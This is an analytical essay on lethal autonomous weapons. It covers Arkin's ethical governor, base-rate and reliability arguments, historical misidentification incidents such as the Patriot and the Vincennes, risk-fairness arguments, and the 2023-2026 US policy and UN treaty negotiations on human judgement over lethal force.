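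Asaro argues that the law already implicitly requires human judgement. Some military lawyers reply that the rules on precautions require an analysis but do not require a human to perform it. The wording does not settle the matter, but it creates a difficulty for weapons that choose targets after launch. The attack's planners can verify only a type of target, because they do not know which one the weapon will find. That may be enough if the weapon searches for warships in a small area of open sea. In a town, officers who had verified that armed men were lawful targets would still know very little about any particular armed man the weapon found.

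### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin and his colleagues at Georgia Tech have written software to apply such rules and tested a prototype in simulation. They call it an ethical governor, after the device that James Watt used to keep steam engines within a safe speed. It sits between the robot's control system and its weapons and can block any shot. People must first authorise the robot to use lethal force, establish a military need for it, and accept responsibility. The governor then works roughly as follows:

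1. The control system proposes an attack on a target.
2. The governor compares the perception system's certainty about what the target is with a threshold set before the mission. If the certainty is too low, it withholds fire, and the robot may try to get a better view.
3. It checks a list of prohibitions taken from the laws of war and the rules of engagement, which are a force's own orders about when to shoot. One prohibits attacks near cultural landmarks. If any prohibition applies, it withholds fire.
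4. It checks a list of obligations. Unless at least one of them requires the attack, it withholds fire.
5. It searches the available weapons and firing positions, starting with the most effective weapon, for a way to stop the target with the least surrounding harm. If the harm is still too great for the target's importance, it tries a less effective weapon. If no weapon is acceptable, it withholds fire.
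6. If the attack has passed every check, the governor permits it. Otherwise it blocks the shot and reports the reason, so that the robot or its operator can make another plan.

This design has real merits. The robot does not fire unless it has a positive reason to, and a single prohibition overrides any number of obligations. Engineers can also read the rules and check that the software applies them, which nobody can do with the parameters of a neural network. But the governor takes much of what it needs as already known:

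| Check | What the governor works out | What it takes as known |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Whether the certainty exceeds the threshold | The target's identity, the certainty and the threshold |
| Prohibitions | Whether any listed prohibition applies | Where the landmarks and hospitals are, whether the person has surrendered, and that the list is complete |
| Obligations | Whether any listed order requires an attack | What the commander's orders mean in this situation |
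| Harm | Which weapon and position do the least damage | Who and what is nearby, the target's importance, and how much harm is too much |

The right-hand column contains nearly everything that makes the laws of war difficult. The governor calculates the answer to Sharkey's easy problem but takes the answer to most of the hard one as an input. Like Smith's proofs, it can guarantee only that the robot's actions agree with its own description of the scene.

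Arkin and his colleagues acknowledge that accurate target identification is a major assumption of their research. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Arkin describes the work as baby steps and lists identification, along with recognising people who can no longer fight, among the "profound technological challenges". He expects engineers to meet them eventually, especially for narrow missions, "but not soon and not easily". Sharkey is right that the governor alone could not distinguish a granny in a wheelchair from a tank, but it is reasonable to build one component before the others are ready, as long as nobody mistakes it for the whole machine.

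Sharkey and Suchman fear that the names will lead people to make that mistake. Arkin's guilt counter, for example, disables the weapons once reported violations push it past a limit. The two compare it to a thermostat and suggest that "weapons disabler" would be a more neutral name. Disabling a weapon after a violation is a good idea, and the software does the same thing under either name. But a minister who hears that a robot feels guilt may assume it has the understanding that guilt requires in a person.

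The rules can also conflict, and Schieman gives the example of vehicles that pick up the wounded. The law protects medical vehicles that display the red cross or red crescent. In counter-insurgency campaigns, rules of engagement have often let soldiers fire on unmarked vehicles, even those that appeared to be giving medical care, because insurgents used such vehicles to recover weapons and intelligence. A governor with both rules would permit an attack on an unmarked vehicle because it had no listed protection. Yet the law on medical vehicles is meant to help the wounded, and a soldier who saw men lifting a casualty into a van might reasonably hesitate. To make the governor hesitate, someone would have to write another rule and decide how it ranked against the first two.

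### Three people at a checkpoint

Suppose a robot with this governor guards a checkpoint on a country road during an insurgency. A farmer walks towards it with a rifle on his shoulder, which he carries to keep wild dogs away from his sheep. He belongs to no armed group, and carrying a rifle does not by itself count as taking part in hostilities, so he is a civilian. But in the training data, most armed men who approached checkpoints in ordinary clothes were fighters, and the perception system labels him a combatant with 96% certainty, above the 95% threshold. The governor then permits the shot, because an order requires the robot to stop fighters from reaching the checkpoint, there is no hospital or landmark nearby, and a single bullet will endanger no one else.

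A sentry who had spent a month on that road would probably know that farmers there carry rifles, and might notice the sheepdog. The engineers could add a rule that a rifle on the shoulder is not a threat. That would save the farmer, but insurgents would soon learn to carry their rifles on their shoulders until they were close.

A child then runs out from behind a wall and points a plastic gun at the checkpoint. A sentry might recognise a game from the laughter or the two other children hiding behind the wall. The machine might detect only a small person aiming a weapon. Engineers could forbid it to fire at anyone below a certain height. This crude rule would work fairly well without any understanding of toys or games, and the risk of following it is acceptable for a robot because, if the gun is real, the army loses some equipment. A frightened nineteen-year-old in the robot's place might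 shoot because he could lose his life.

The third person is an enemy soldier in uniform. He is a lawful target until he "clearly expresses an intention to surrender", and he is protected after that only if he attempts neither a hostile act nor an escape. A camera could probably recognise a soldier dropping his rifle and raising both hands, but this soldier has a broken arm, so he raises only the other, and his rifle still hangs from its strap. He keeps walking towards the checkpoint because his own side may shoot him if he stops. A rule that required two raised hands and no weapon would let the robot kill him, but a looser rule would protect an attacker who waved before he fired. Attackers do sometimes pretend to surrender in order to kill, although it is illegal.

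The Protocol protects anyone who "is recognized or who, in the circumstances, should be recognized" as out of the fight. On a natural reading, an army could not excuse killing this man by showing that its robot had never learned to recognise a one-armed surrender, if any soldier there would have understood it. The Protocol's rule on doubt doesn't settle this case, because it covers doubt about whether someone is a civilian, and this man plainly isn't one.

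### When nearly everyone is a civilian

These cases might be acceptable if they were rare, and a high score in testing might suggest that they are. But the share of civilians among the people a machine flags also depends on how many civilians are nearby. Suppose 1,000 people pass through the checkpoint in a week, and 20 of them are combatants. A detector flags 95% of the combatants and wrongly flags only 2% of the civilians.

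| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combatants | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| Civilians | about 20 | about 960 | 980 |

About half of the people it flags are civilians. More exactly, the chance that a flagged person is a combatant is

(0.95 × 0.02) ÷ (0.95 × 0.02 + 0.02 × 0.98) ≈ 0.49

In the numerator, 0.95 is the share of combatants that the detector flags, and 0.02 is the share of the crowd who are combatants. The denominator adds the civilians whom the detector flags by mistake. If the same detector were used on a front line where half of the 1,000 people were combatants, it would flag 475 combatants and 10 civilians, so only about 2% of those it flagged would be civilians. If an army tested the detector there and then moved it to a village road, civilians would make up a much larger share of the people flagged, even with the same code.

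For 99% of the people flagged at the checkpoint to be combatants, engineers would have to cut the false alarms from one civilian in 50 to about one in 5,000. Adding a second check seems easier, but how much it helps depends on whether its errors are related to those of the first. If they were unrelated, running the detector again on the flagged people would flag about 18 combatants and fewer than one civilian. But they would be related, because the farmer whom the detector flagged for having a rifle would still have it. A second check helps much more if it uses a different kind of information, for example if someone calls out to the farmer and he answers, which is close to Quéguiner's advice.

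A human sentry who suspected 2% of civilians would also suspect about as many civilians as combatants. He would not normally shoot everyone he suspected, though, because he could stop and question them. A robot could do some of this too, if its designers treated a flag as a reason to investigate and not as permission to fire.

### Holding fire when in doubt

Arkin has a good reply to examples like these. A soldier may shoot first because he is afraid of dying, but a robot does not need to protect itself, so it can wait until it is sure. The Protocol also says that an attacker who is unsure whether someone is a civilian must assume that they are. Together these points suggest an instruction that fits in one line of code: fire only if the probability that the target is a combatant exceeds some threshold.

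The instruction works only if the machine's probabilities are right. Engineers call a detector calibrated if, among all the people to whom it gives a 90% chance of being combatants, about 90% are. A detector calibrated on the front line, where half the people were combatants, would be overconfident at the checkpoint. Under the error rates above, a flag that meant a 98% chance of a combatant on the front line would mean a 49% chance at the checkpoint. Engineers can correct for this if they know what share of the people there are combatants, but an army fighting an insurgency is often still trying to find that out.

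Unfamiliar cases are harder to correct for, because the machine has to be uncertain about exactly the people its training did not prepare it for. A system that has never seen a one-armed surrender may detect nothing unusual about the soldier and give him the same high probability as any other armed man in uniform. The kitchen robot had the same problem recognising which plates to ask about. An enemy can make it worse by fooling the system, as researchers did when they designed a turtle that a classifier identified as a rifle.

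Someone also has to choose the threshold. Suppose a commander considers killing a civilian 99 times as bad as letting a combatant go. If *p* is the probability that the target is a combatant, firing is the better choice on her values only if

*p* × 1 > (1 − *p*) × 99

which means that *p* must be greater than 0.99. If the suspect seems to be about to throw a grenade into a crowd, letting him go becomes much worse and she might accept a lower figure. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, object for a related reason to the idea that the law sets one fixed level of "certain enough". They argue that this neither reflects how armed forces choose targets nor captures the balance that the law is trying to strike. Arkin's governor can have a different threshold for each mission, but the grenade appears in the middle of one. The machine would have to adjust its own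 threshold to the stakes, so it would again have to judge what mattered in the situation.

A machine can avoid these problems by being so cautious that it hardly ever fires. That is acceptable for a robot guarding an empty warehouse, but commanders would buy few such machines for anything else, and those who did would be under pressure to lower the threshold for firing. When the weapon is protecting people, they can also be harmed because it didn't fire.

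### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot air defence system, which Arkin lists among existing weapons with some autonomy, protects people in this way. Its operators may have a minute or less to stop an incoming missile. During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, an American Patriot battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to base, killing both crew members.

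The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, published in 2004, found that the Patriot's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The way the aircraft was flying met the computer's criteria for one. The battery's crew sent an electronic signal asking the aircraft to identify itself and received no reply, so they fired in self-defence. The criteria were broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The inquiry thought they should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq was known to have.

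On 2 April another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. American investigators found that the system had mistaken the jet for a ballistic missile. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, noted in a 2005 report on the Patriot's performance that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties in a region with some 60 Patriot units. The units could therefore have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very unlikely error could be expected to kill someone. The Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles in the same campaign, so friendly aircraft vastly outnumbered the real targets, as civilians did at the checkpoint.

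Telling a jet from a missile should be much easier than telling a farmer from an insurgent. Jets and missiles differ in size and speed, and friendly aircraft carry equipment for identifying themselves, though it does not always work. The people supervising the Patriots had to rely largely on the same computer that had made the mistake, and they had been trained to react quickly and trust it. The British inquiry concluded that if the crew had held fire a little longer, the Tornado's path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it. The crew could not have known that, and if the symbol on their screen had been correct, waiting could have killed them.

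## How reliable a machine that kills would have to be

The Patriot killed three allied airmen in 2003, and armies still use it, presumably because they think stopping missiles is worth the risk. People use many machines with imperfect specifications. An imperfect specification rules out a machine only if it keeps the makers from making the machine as reliable as it has to be. So someone has to decide how reliable a weapon must be, and then find out whether it meets that standard.

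### Bridges and malaria pills

In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2016) adapt the engineering term "tolerance level" for the degree of reliability that a system has to meet. To set it, people weigh the system's value and the cost of building it against the harm its failures would cause and who would bear that harm. A bridge's tolerance level might require it to last 100 years and withstand temperatures from −20 to 50 degrees, a magnitude 5 earthquake, and vehicles of up to 5 tons.

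If the bridge collapses, the tolerance level helps settle who is to blame. It may be a driver who crossed in a 7-ton truck, or an engineer who put too much sand in the concrete. But if the heaviest rain in 300 years sweeps the bridge away, nobody may be to blame, because building it to survive such rain would have used up money that people needed more for other things.

For some products, a single failure doesn't show whether the product meets its tolerance level. Mefloquine protects people against malaria but makes some of them hallucinate. Suppose regulators accept hallucinations in one patient in 1,000. If Andy takes the drug and hallucinates, nobody can tell from his case alone whether the drug meets that level, because that depends on how many other patients hallucinate. The manufacturer may owe Andy compensation, but selling him the drug was not necessarily wrong.

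Simpson and Müller think the same reasoning could apply to autonomous weapons. Governments would set a tolerance level, engineers would build robots to meet it, and commanders would use them only in the conditions it covered. If everyone did this and a robot still killed one civilian for every 100 combatants, the deaths would be tragic, but there might be nobody to blame. This follows only if the tolerance level is not "strict", meaning it does not demand perfect reliability.

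### Who bears the risk

The best argument for a strict reliability standard is about fairness. A country that sends robots instead of soldiers keeps its own people safe, while civilians on the other side risk death from a malfunction. These civilians never agreed to the risk and seem to gain nothing from it. Simpson and Müller compare them to the rats, badgers and moles in a version of *The Wind in the Willows* where only toads have cars and the other animals always walk.

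Saving lives overall does not answer this complaint. To show why, Simpson and Müller build on an example by the philosopher James Lenman, in which 20 million people each have a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying and a government can choose among policies to reduce the risk:

| Policy | Risk of death | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
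| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| G | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |
| H | 1 in 2 million for everyone | 10 |

F saves more lives than E, but it makes a million people five times as likely to die as before, for the benefit of everyone else. G is also unequal, but it leaves nobody worse off than before. H would be fairer than G, but it is not available in a war between robots and people, because the robots' side has no soldiers at risk.

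Simpson and Müller argue that if robots killed fewer civilians than human troops would, using them would be like a council building a dam above a valley that often floods. The villagers face a new risk, that the dam will burst, but they are less likely to drown than before. A robot's tolerance level must therefore be set so that civilians face less risk than they would from an all-human army, and as little risk as the technology allows.

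The comparison with the dam is incomplete because the council did not cause the floods, whereas a country that sends robots would otherwise send soldiers, so it is responsible for both risks. *Robots and Respect* makes a similar objection to the claim that some civilians would prefer robots. Civilians may well prefer robots to frightened, badly trained soldiers, but they choose under threat, so their choice does not justify using either. This objection is serious if the country has no right to fight the war. If it has that right, the civilians have good reason to want the safer weapon, and Simpson and Müller's argument works for choosing between two means of fighting the same war.

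Simpson and Müller accept that this argument does not show that robots would save lives overall, because governments might go to war more readily if their own soldiers were safe. If robots halved the civilian deaths in each war but wars became three times as common, total civilian deaths would rise by half.

Simpson and Müller also consider the horror many people feel at the idea of a robot hunting them. Some might prefer a higher risk of being killed by a person to a lower risk of being killed by a machine, much as some shoppers would rather pay a higher price than a lower total that includes tax. A related objection is that sending a machine to kill someone is disrespectful. Simpson and Müller reply that what counts as disrespect is partly a matter of convention, and they expect people to get used to robots, as they got used to artillery and supermarket self-checkouts. That is a guess,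 and familiarity does not always lead to acceptance. Armies had used antipersonnel mines for decades before most governments agreed to ban them in 1997.

### Soldiers as the standard

Applying the first condition requires knowing how much risk soldiers pose to civilians. Arkin thinks they pose a great deal. He lists reasons soldiers commit war crimes, including revenge for dead comrades, unclear orders, poor training, pressure to produce a high body count, and enjoyment of the power to kill.

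He relies partly on a 2006 survey of American soldiers and marines in Iraq by the US Surgeon General's office. Wood reports in *The Problem with Killer Robots* that only 47% of the soldiers and 38% of the marines thought non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect. Four per cent of the soldiers and 7% of the marines admitted to having harmed a non-combatant unnecessarily. Troops with high levels of anger were twice as likely to behave unethically.

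A robot does not get angry, it can wait when it is unsure, and it may have sensors that people lack, such as radar that works through walls. Arkin adds that robots serving alongside soldiers could record and report misconduct, which might discourage it. He thinks there might even be a moral duty to use robots if they complied with the laws of war better than people do, but he supported a moratorium until they could meet international standards.

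The survey makes it hard to argue that human soldiers are reliably humane. But it covered attitudes and conduct and did not measure how often soldiers kill civilians, which is the number Simpson and Müller need, or how often robots would. Suppose that out of every ten civilians whom soldiers wrongly kill, four die because a soldier was angry or afraid and six because a soldier mistook them for fighters. Using robots instead would prevent the first four deaths, but if the robots mistook civilians for fighters twice as often, they would kill twelve.

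Wood grants Arkin's claims for the sake of argument and draws a different conclusion. If a robot can aim better than any sniper and can safely take risks to get closer, it seldom needs to kill anyone, and the laws of war prohibit weapons that cause unnecessary suffering. This argument is less persuasive for a robot that attacks tanks than for one that guards a checkpoint. But it suggests a practical way to lower the reliability a robot needs. If the checkpoint robot could only block the road and call for help, mistaking the farmer for an insurgent would delay him by an hour rather than kill him.

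### Petrov and the *Vincennes*

Two famous incidents seem to support opposite sides of the comparison. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Tension was already high because a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner earlier that month. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, had to judge whether the attack was real, and he told his superiors it was a false alarm. He thought nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, he did not trust the new system, and ground radars had not confirmed the launches. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight on high clouds for missiles.

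On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when an airliner took off from the Iranian city of Bandar Abbas. The crew mistook it for a fighter descending to attack. The airliner was transmitting a civilian identification code, and the ship's system had correctly recorded that it was climbing. About seven minutes after take-off, the *Vincennes* shot it down and killed all 290 people on board. Arkin cites the case as an example of "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress fit new information to what they already believe.

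Petrov's main reason for doubting the alarm depended on why people start wars, which was not in the satellite system's model. An engineer could have added a rule afterwards to ignore small attacks, but an enemy who learned of it could have begun with a small one. The crew of the *Vincennes* made an error that a very simple program would have avoided by comparing each altitude reading with the next. That program might still have shot down the airliner for another reason, just as the Patriot shot down the Tornado.

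These cases show that people can catch a machine's mistake and that they can misread a machine's correct data, but not which happens more often. Petrov is famous because he was right, and nobody has a list of all the officers who received a false alarm and believed it. Petrov later said that he had not been certain, and that a colleague might have reported an attack. Neither incident involved an autonomous weapon, and in both, people and machines worked together.

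The two men in charge also faced different risks. If Petrov was wrong, his country would lose a few minutes' warning, but if the captain of the *Vincennes* wrongly held fire, his crew could die. A ship with no one on board could have waited longer, which supports Arkin's point about self-preservation.

### What clean tests can establish

Famous cases do not show how often a machine fails, so people have to measure its failure rate. If a machine fails independently in a share *p* of cases, its chance of getting through *n* trials without failing is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. A machine that fails once in 1,000 cases has only about a 5% chance of passing 3,000 trials, because 0.999<sup>3000</sup> ≈ 0.05. If a machine passes them all, its testers can say with 95% confidence that it fails less than once in 1,000 cases. In general, *n* trials without a failure give a 95% upper limit of about 3/*n*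 on the failure rate.

Showing that a machine is reliable takes a very large number of trials when failures are rare. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill people no more often than human drivers do. American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years if they drove day and night at 25 miles an hour. If their death rate was about the same as the human rate, estimating it to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years of driving by the same 100 cars.

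By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human at the wheel, almost reaching the lower figure of 275 million. But in September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell, and was killed by another car, which drove off, according to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*. The Waymo may not have been at fault, but the human figure also counts deaths regardless of fault. With one death, the distance needed rises to about 435 million miles. Philip Koopman, who has long studied the safety of driverless cars, thinks it will take a billion miles to find out how their death rate compares with that of human drivers. He told The New Republic, in *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths*, that "no one has enough data to know anything about fatalities yet".

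Ordinary crashes are common enough that driverless cars can be compared with human drivers much sooner. In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) reports that Waymo cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers over about 50 million miles, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. This is good evidence that the cars are safer in the conditions where they drove. The difference ranged from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. In *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, Jacobs adds that the human average includes drunk and tired drivers, and that the Waymo cars mostly used slower city streets.

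Strictly, a record like this is evidence only about the version of the software that was driving, because an update can introduce a new fault, as Waymo's trouble with school buses showed.

An army could collect similar evidence at a checkpoint. It could disconnect the robot's gun, leave the decisions to soldiers, and record each time the robot would have fired. Suppose soldiers there wrongly shoot one civilian in every 10,000 who pass. To show that the robot is no worse, the army would need about 30,000 civilians to pass without the robot wrongly deciding to fire. At 1,000 civilians a week, that would take about 30 weeks. Simulation could not replace this test, because simulated villagers do only what somebody thought to include. An army could not test a machine this way for a nuclear crisis.

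However, if the 30,000 crossings are the daily trips of 600 villagers, they are not independent. A robot that has judged a farmer correctly once will probably judge him correctly tomorrow. The test is closer to 600 trials than to 30,000, and 600 trials without an error support an upper limit no lower than one error in 200. There may also be no villager who surrenders with a broken arm, so even a perfect record would reveal little about how the robot would treat someone who did.

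### Enemies and copies

The 3/*n* rule assumes that the cases a machine will meet resemble those in the test, but an enemy can change which cases the machine meets. Suppose a robot wrongly fires at only one civilian in 10,000, because it mistakes a certain long-handled tool for a rifle and villagers rarely carry one. Insurgents who discover this, and want to turn the village against the army, could hand out the tools. The robot would then fire at civilians more often than it did in the test, even though the test measured its error rate correctly.

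Simpson and Müller expect enemies to try camouflage and human shields, and do not think this undermines their case. They are right about most camouflage, which helps combatants escape without putting civilians in more danger. But a trick that makes robots fire at civilians raises the risk to civilians, which has to stay below the human level. An army should hire experts to attack its own robot before using it. If they fail, that is evidence that attackers with similar skill and time would also fail, but a cleverer enemy might still succeed.

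An enemy trick that fools one robot will probably fool every robot with the same software, whereas one that fools a human sentry may not fool the next. Suppose an army has 1,000 robots, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing dangerously each day. On average, one robot will fail per day. If the failures are independent, most days will have two or fewer, and engineers can study each failure and repair the rest of the robots. If the failures have a common cause, such as a faulty update or an unusual kind of light, there may be none for years, and then all 1,000 robots may fail on the same day. The chance of this happening at least once in 1,000 days is about 63%.

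The average number of failures is the same in both cases, so the two would count as equally safe under a tolerance level that sets only an average. But when all the robots fail together, nobody has time to learn from the first failure. This removes the cycle of use, failure and modification that Thompson thought made complex systems acceptable. An advantage of shared software is that one repair fixes every copy. Waymo updated all the cars with the school bus fault in under two weeks, which would be impossible with thousands of human drivers. The advantage is much smaller if the fault appears during a battle.

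An army could use several kinds of robot with different software, so that fewer would fail at once. This helps less if the makers trained them on the same data, because they may then share the same gaps.

### Guns that protect ships

A common reply is that many weapons never need common sense. Many navies fit their ships with guns such as the Phalanx, which can detect, track and shoot at incoming missiles without human input. A missile flying just above the waves may leave the crew only seconds to react. The gun can recognise it by its speed, height and direction, which instruments measure well. The missile carries no one who could surrender or be wounded, or whose intentions would matter. A navy can test the gun by firing dummy missiles at it.

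The risk is also distributed more fairly than in Simpson and Müller's example of the toads. At sea, the people the gun is most likely to hit by mistake are often in the same fleet, and the gun protects many of them. In February 1991, during the Gulf War, the battleship USS *Missouri* released chaff, a cloud of metal strips meant to confuse an Iraqi missile's radar. The Phalanx on a nearby American frigate fired at the chaff, and a few rounds hit the *Missouri*. Nobody was killed. Navies kept the gun despite this typical failure of specification, and it is hard to say they were wrong.

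What makes this setting narrow is not that it is at sea. The *Vincennes* was at sea, under a route used by airliners. A setting is narrow when civilians are rare, when physical measurements are enough to identify a target, when nobody's intentions affect whether it is lawful to attack, and when all of this will remain true for as long as the weapon is on. *Robots and Respect* suggests several other candidates, including combat between aircraft and attacks on submarines and tanks. They meet these conditions to different degrees:

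| Setting | Civilians nearby | What identifies a target | What still needs judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's gun firing at missiles | Usually few | Speed, height and direction | Whether friendly or civilian aircraft may come into range |
| Hunting submarines | Very few | Sound | Whether the submarine is neutral or disabled |
| Attacking tanks in an evacuated area | Few, if everyone left | Shape and heat | Whether people stayed behind, or a crew is surrendering |
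| Guarding a village checkpoint | Nearly everyone | Nothing an instrument can measure | Almost everything |

It can be hard to tell whether even a warship is still a threat. One that is holed below the waterline and needs its whole crew to stay afloat is not, but may look the same on radar as a ship that can still fight. *Robots and Respect* discusses "surrender beacons", which ships and vehicles could switch on to show that they had stopped fighting. But a crew could use a beacon only if it still worked, and an enemy could switch one on and keep firing.

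Advocates are also tempted to widen the category of targets. Simpson and Müller plausibly suggest that robots could patrol a border and attack only tanks and artillery, which have distinctive shapes and heat patterns. They then extend this to Syria and northern Iraq, where they suggest robots could attack pick-up trucks with mounted machine guns in areas where Islamic State was known to operate. A robot could probably be trained to recognise such a truck from camera images, but several of the groups fighting Islamic State drove the same trucks.

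## Rules that require human judgement over lethal force

Governments that want weapons that choose their own targets usually promise that people will keep exercising judgement over the use of force. Somebody has to decide, for example, whether a stretch of sea or a road full of pick-up trucks is a suitable place for such a weapon. The protection this offers depends on what people judge, and on whether they do so before or after the weapon finds a target.

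### The American directive

The US Defense Department made such a promise in Directive 3000.09, which it issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. Under the directive, designers must build autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) quotes the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon, which is the usual one but explicitly includes weapons that an operator can override. The department therefore does not require a person to approve each target, and a commander's decision to switch the weapon on may count as the appropriate level of judgement.

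In 2018, American diplomats told other governments that "appropriate" was a flexible term because no single level of human judgement suits every weapon and situation. They have a point, since a ship's gun would stop few missiles if an officer had to approve every burst, while a gun at a village checkpoint would be dangerous if it could fire without approval. But the directive sets no minimum for either case, and the officials who decide what is appropriate work for the department seeking the weapon.

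The directive's procedures are more definite. Engineers must test weapons against opponents who adapt, as the marines did when they hid from DARPA's camera. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use, though the deputy secretary can waive this review if the military need is urgent. The directive is internal policy, so the department can rewrite it without asking Congress.

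### What AI companies allow

In early 2026 the department, by then also called the Department of War, pressed Anthropic to change its terms of use, which prohibited fully autonomous weapons. Amodei refused because he considered today's models too unreliable. *The Final Stretch Before the Finishing Line* (Varella, 2026) reports that the government then designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and that within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department.

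Varella also quotes what she calls the alleged wording of OpenAI's contract, under which the system may not direct autonomous weapons on its own if a law, a regulation or the department's own policy "requires human control". If the quoted wording is accurate, the clause may forbid very little, because the directive requires human judgement but leaves open whether anyone controls the weapon after activation.

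Another difference is that Amodei refused on the grounds that the models do not yet work well enough, while OpenAI's clause is about who has authority over the weapon. Even a very unreliable model could comply with the clause.

### The Geneva draft

Governments have discussed common rules for lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties. From 2024 to 2026, a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on LAWS worked on a draft that its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised during the talks. Under the December 2025 version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is needed to keep these weapons' use and effects lawful.

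The draft lists ways for states to provide it:

- A human assesses the legal obligations, within a responsible chain of command.
- The people responsible can adequately anticipate and control the weapon's effects, for instance by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks.
- The weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, including by learning during the mission.
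- Someone can deactivate the weapon in time, or it can deactivate or destroy itself.
- The weapon stays within a defined perimeter and attacks only military objects.

The last measure would keep the robot away from the village checkpoint, because farmers and insurgents are not objects. But the draft only recommends these measures, using the word "should", and does not explicitly ban weapons that target people. Human Rights Watch wants such a ban.

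### How the wording changed

The November 2024 draft was stricter. It would have prohibited weapons that operate without context-appropriate human control and judgement, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. By December 2025, the draft no longer included that prohibition and instead said that states should ensure human judgement. The remaining bans covered weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as the laws of war require, and weapons that otherwise cannot comply with those laws.

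The chair had also removed a requirement that a weapon's effects be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to those responsible for using it. In January 2026 he consulted organisations and states that are not parties to the treaty, and several asked him to restore that language, according to *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026). Human Rights Watch argued that human control is not meaningful without those four qualities.

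This objection is only partly right about predictability, because the December draft still required people to be able to anticipate the effects. The loss of "reliable" matters more, because a commander may anticipate that her weapon will misidentify one target in ten and judge that acceptable. "Traceable" matters after an attack, when investigators need to find out why the weapon fired. "Explainable" is the hardest requirement to satisfy, and a strict version might have excluded most weapons that rely on neural networks.

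The wording continued to change in 2026. In March the United States rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to Varella. On 3 September, a day before the group had to finish, in den Bosch presented another draft. According to the United Nations' transcript, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he had deleted a paragraph because some delegations would not accept "shall" and he thought "should" might weaken existing obligations. Austria regretted losing the paragraph's content on manufacturing. Another paragraph had required states to ensure that people understand a weapon's capabilities and limitations. He had changed it to require only that these be understandable, because understanding is difficult to ensure.

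The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye had already said that the references to "control and human judgment" create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. It also took the text to permit autonomous functions within limits that a human has authorised in advance. In the quoted phrase, "human" no longer applies to "control". A government could therefore support the report and still field a weapon that nobody supervises once it is switched on.

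### The November conference

The report went to a review conference in Geneva, where any one of the 128 parties could block a decision. The talks ended early on 21 November 2026. AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that countries agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules. The conference president explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate".

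About 100 countries supported binding rules, according to Reuters' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, collects other outlets' accounts of what the main participants wanted:

| Country | Position |
|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Panama | Start negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing without human control |
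| France | A document with binding and non-binding parts |
| Germany | An "international instrument" instead of a binding protocol |
| United States | Five more years of talks on optional guidelines |
| Britain, South Korea, Japan, Türkiye, Israel | Resisted binding rules, according to two EU diplomats |
| Russia | No formal negotiations |

Some of the countries that wanted a treaty softened their demands in the last hours because they feared leaving with nothing. Campaigners called the result a "watered-down mandate". The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called it a significant achievement but acknowledged that people could view it pessimistically. The Pentagon is not waiting for the outcome and set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October.

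### The case for existing law

Governments that oppose a treaty on autonomous weapons still accept that these weapons should be subject to rules. In the United Nations' transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the Russian delegate argues that the laws of war already apply fully to weapons that use artificial intelligence. He adds that such weapons could reduce the harm done in war, and that human control is important but each state should choose its form. ThePrint reports that the United States and others also consider existing law sufficient. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists draft articles based on that law, which the United States, Britain and nine other countries submitted that year.

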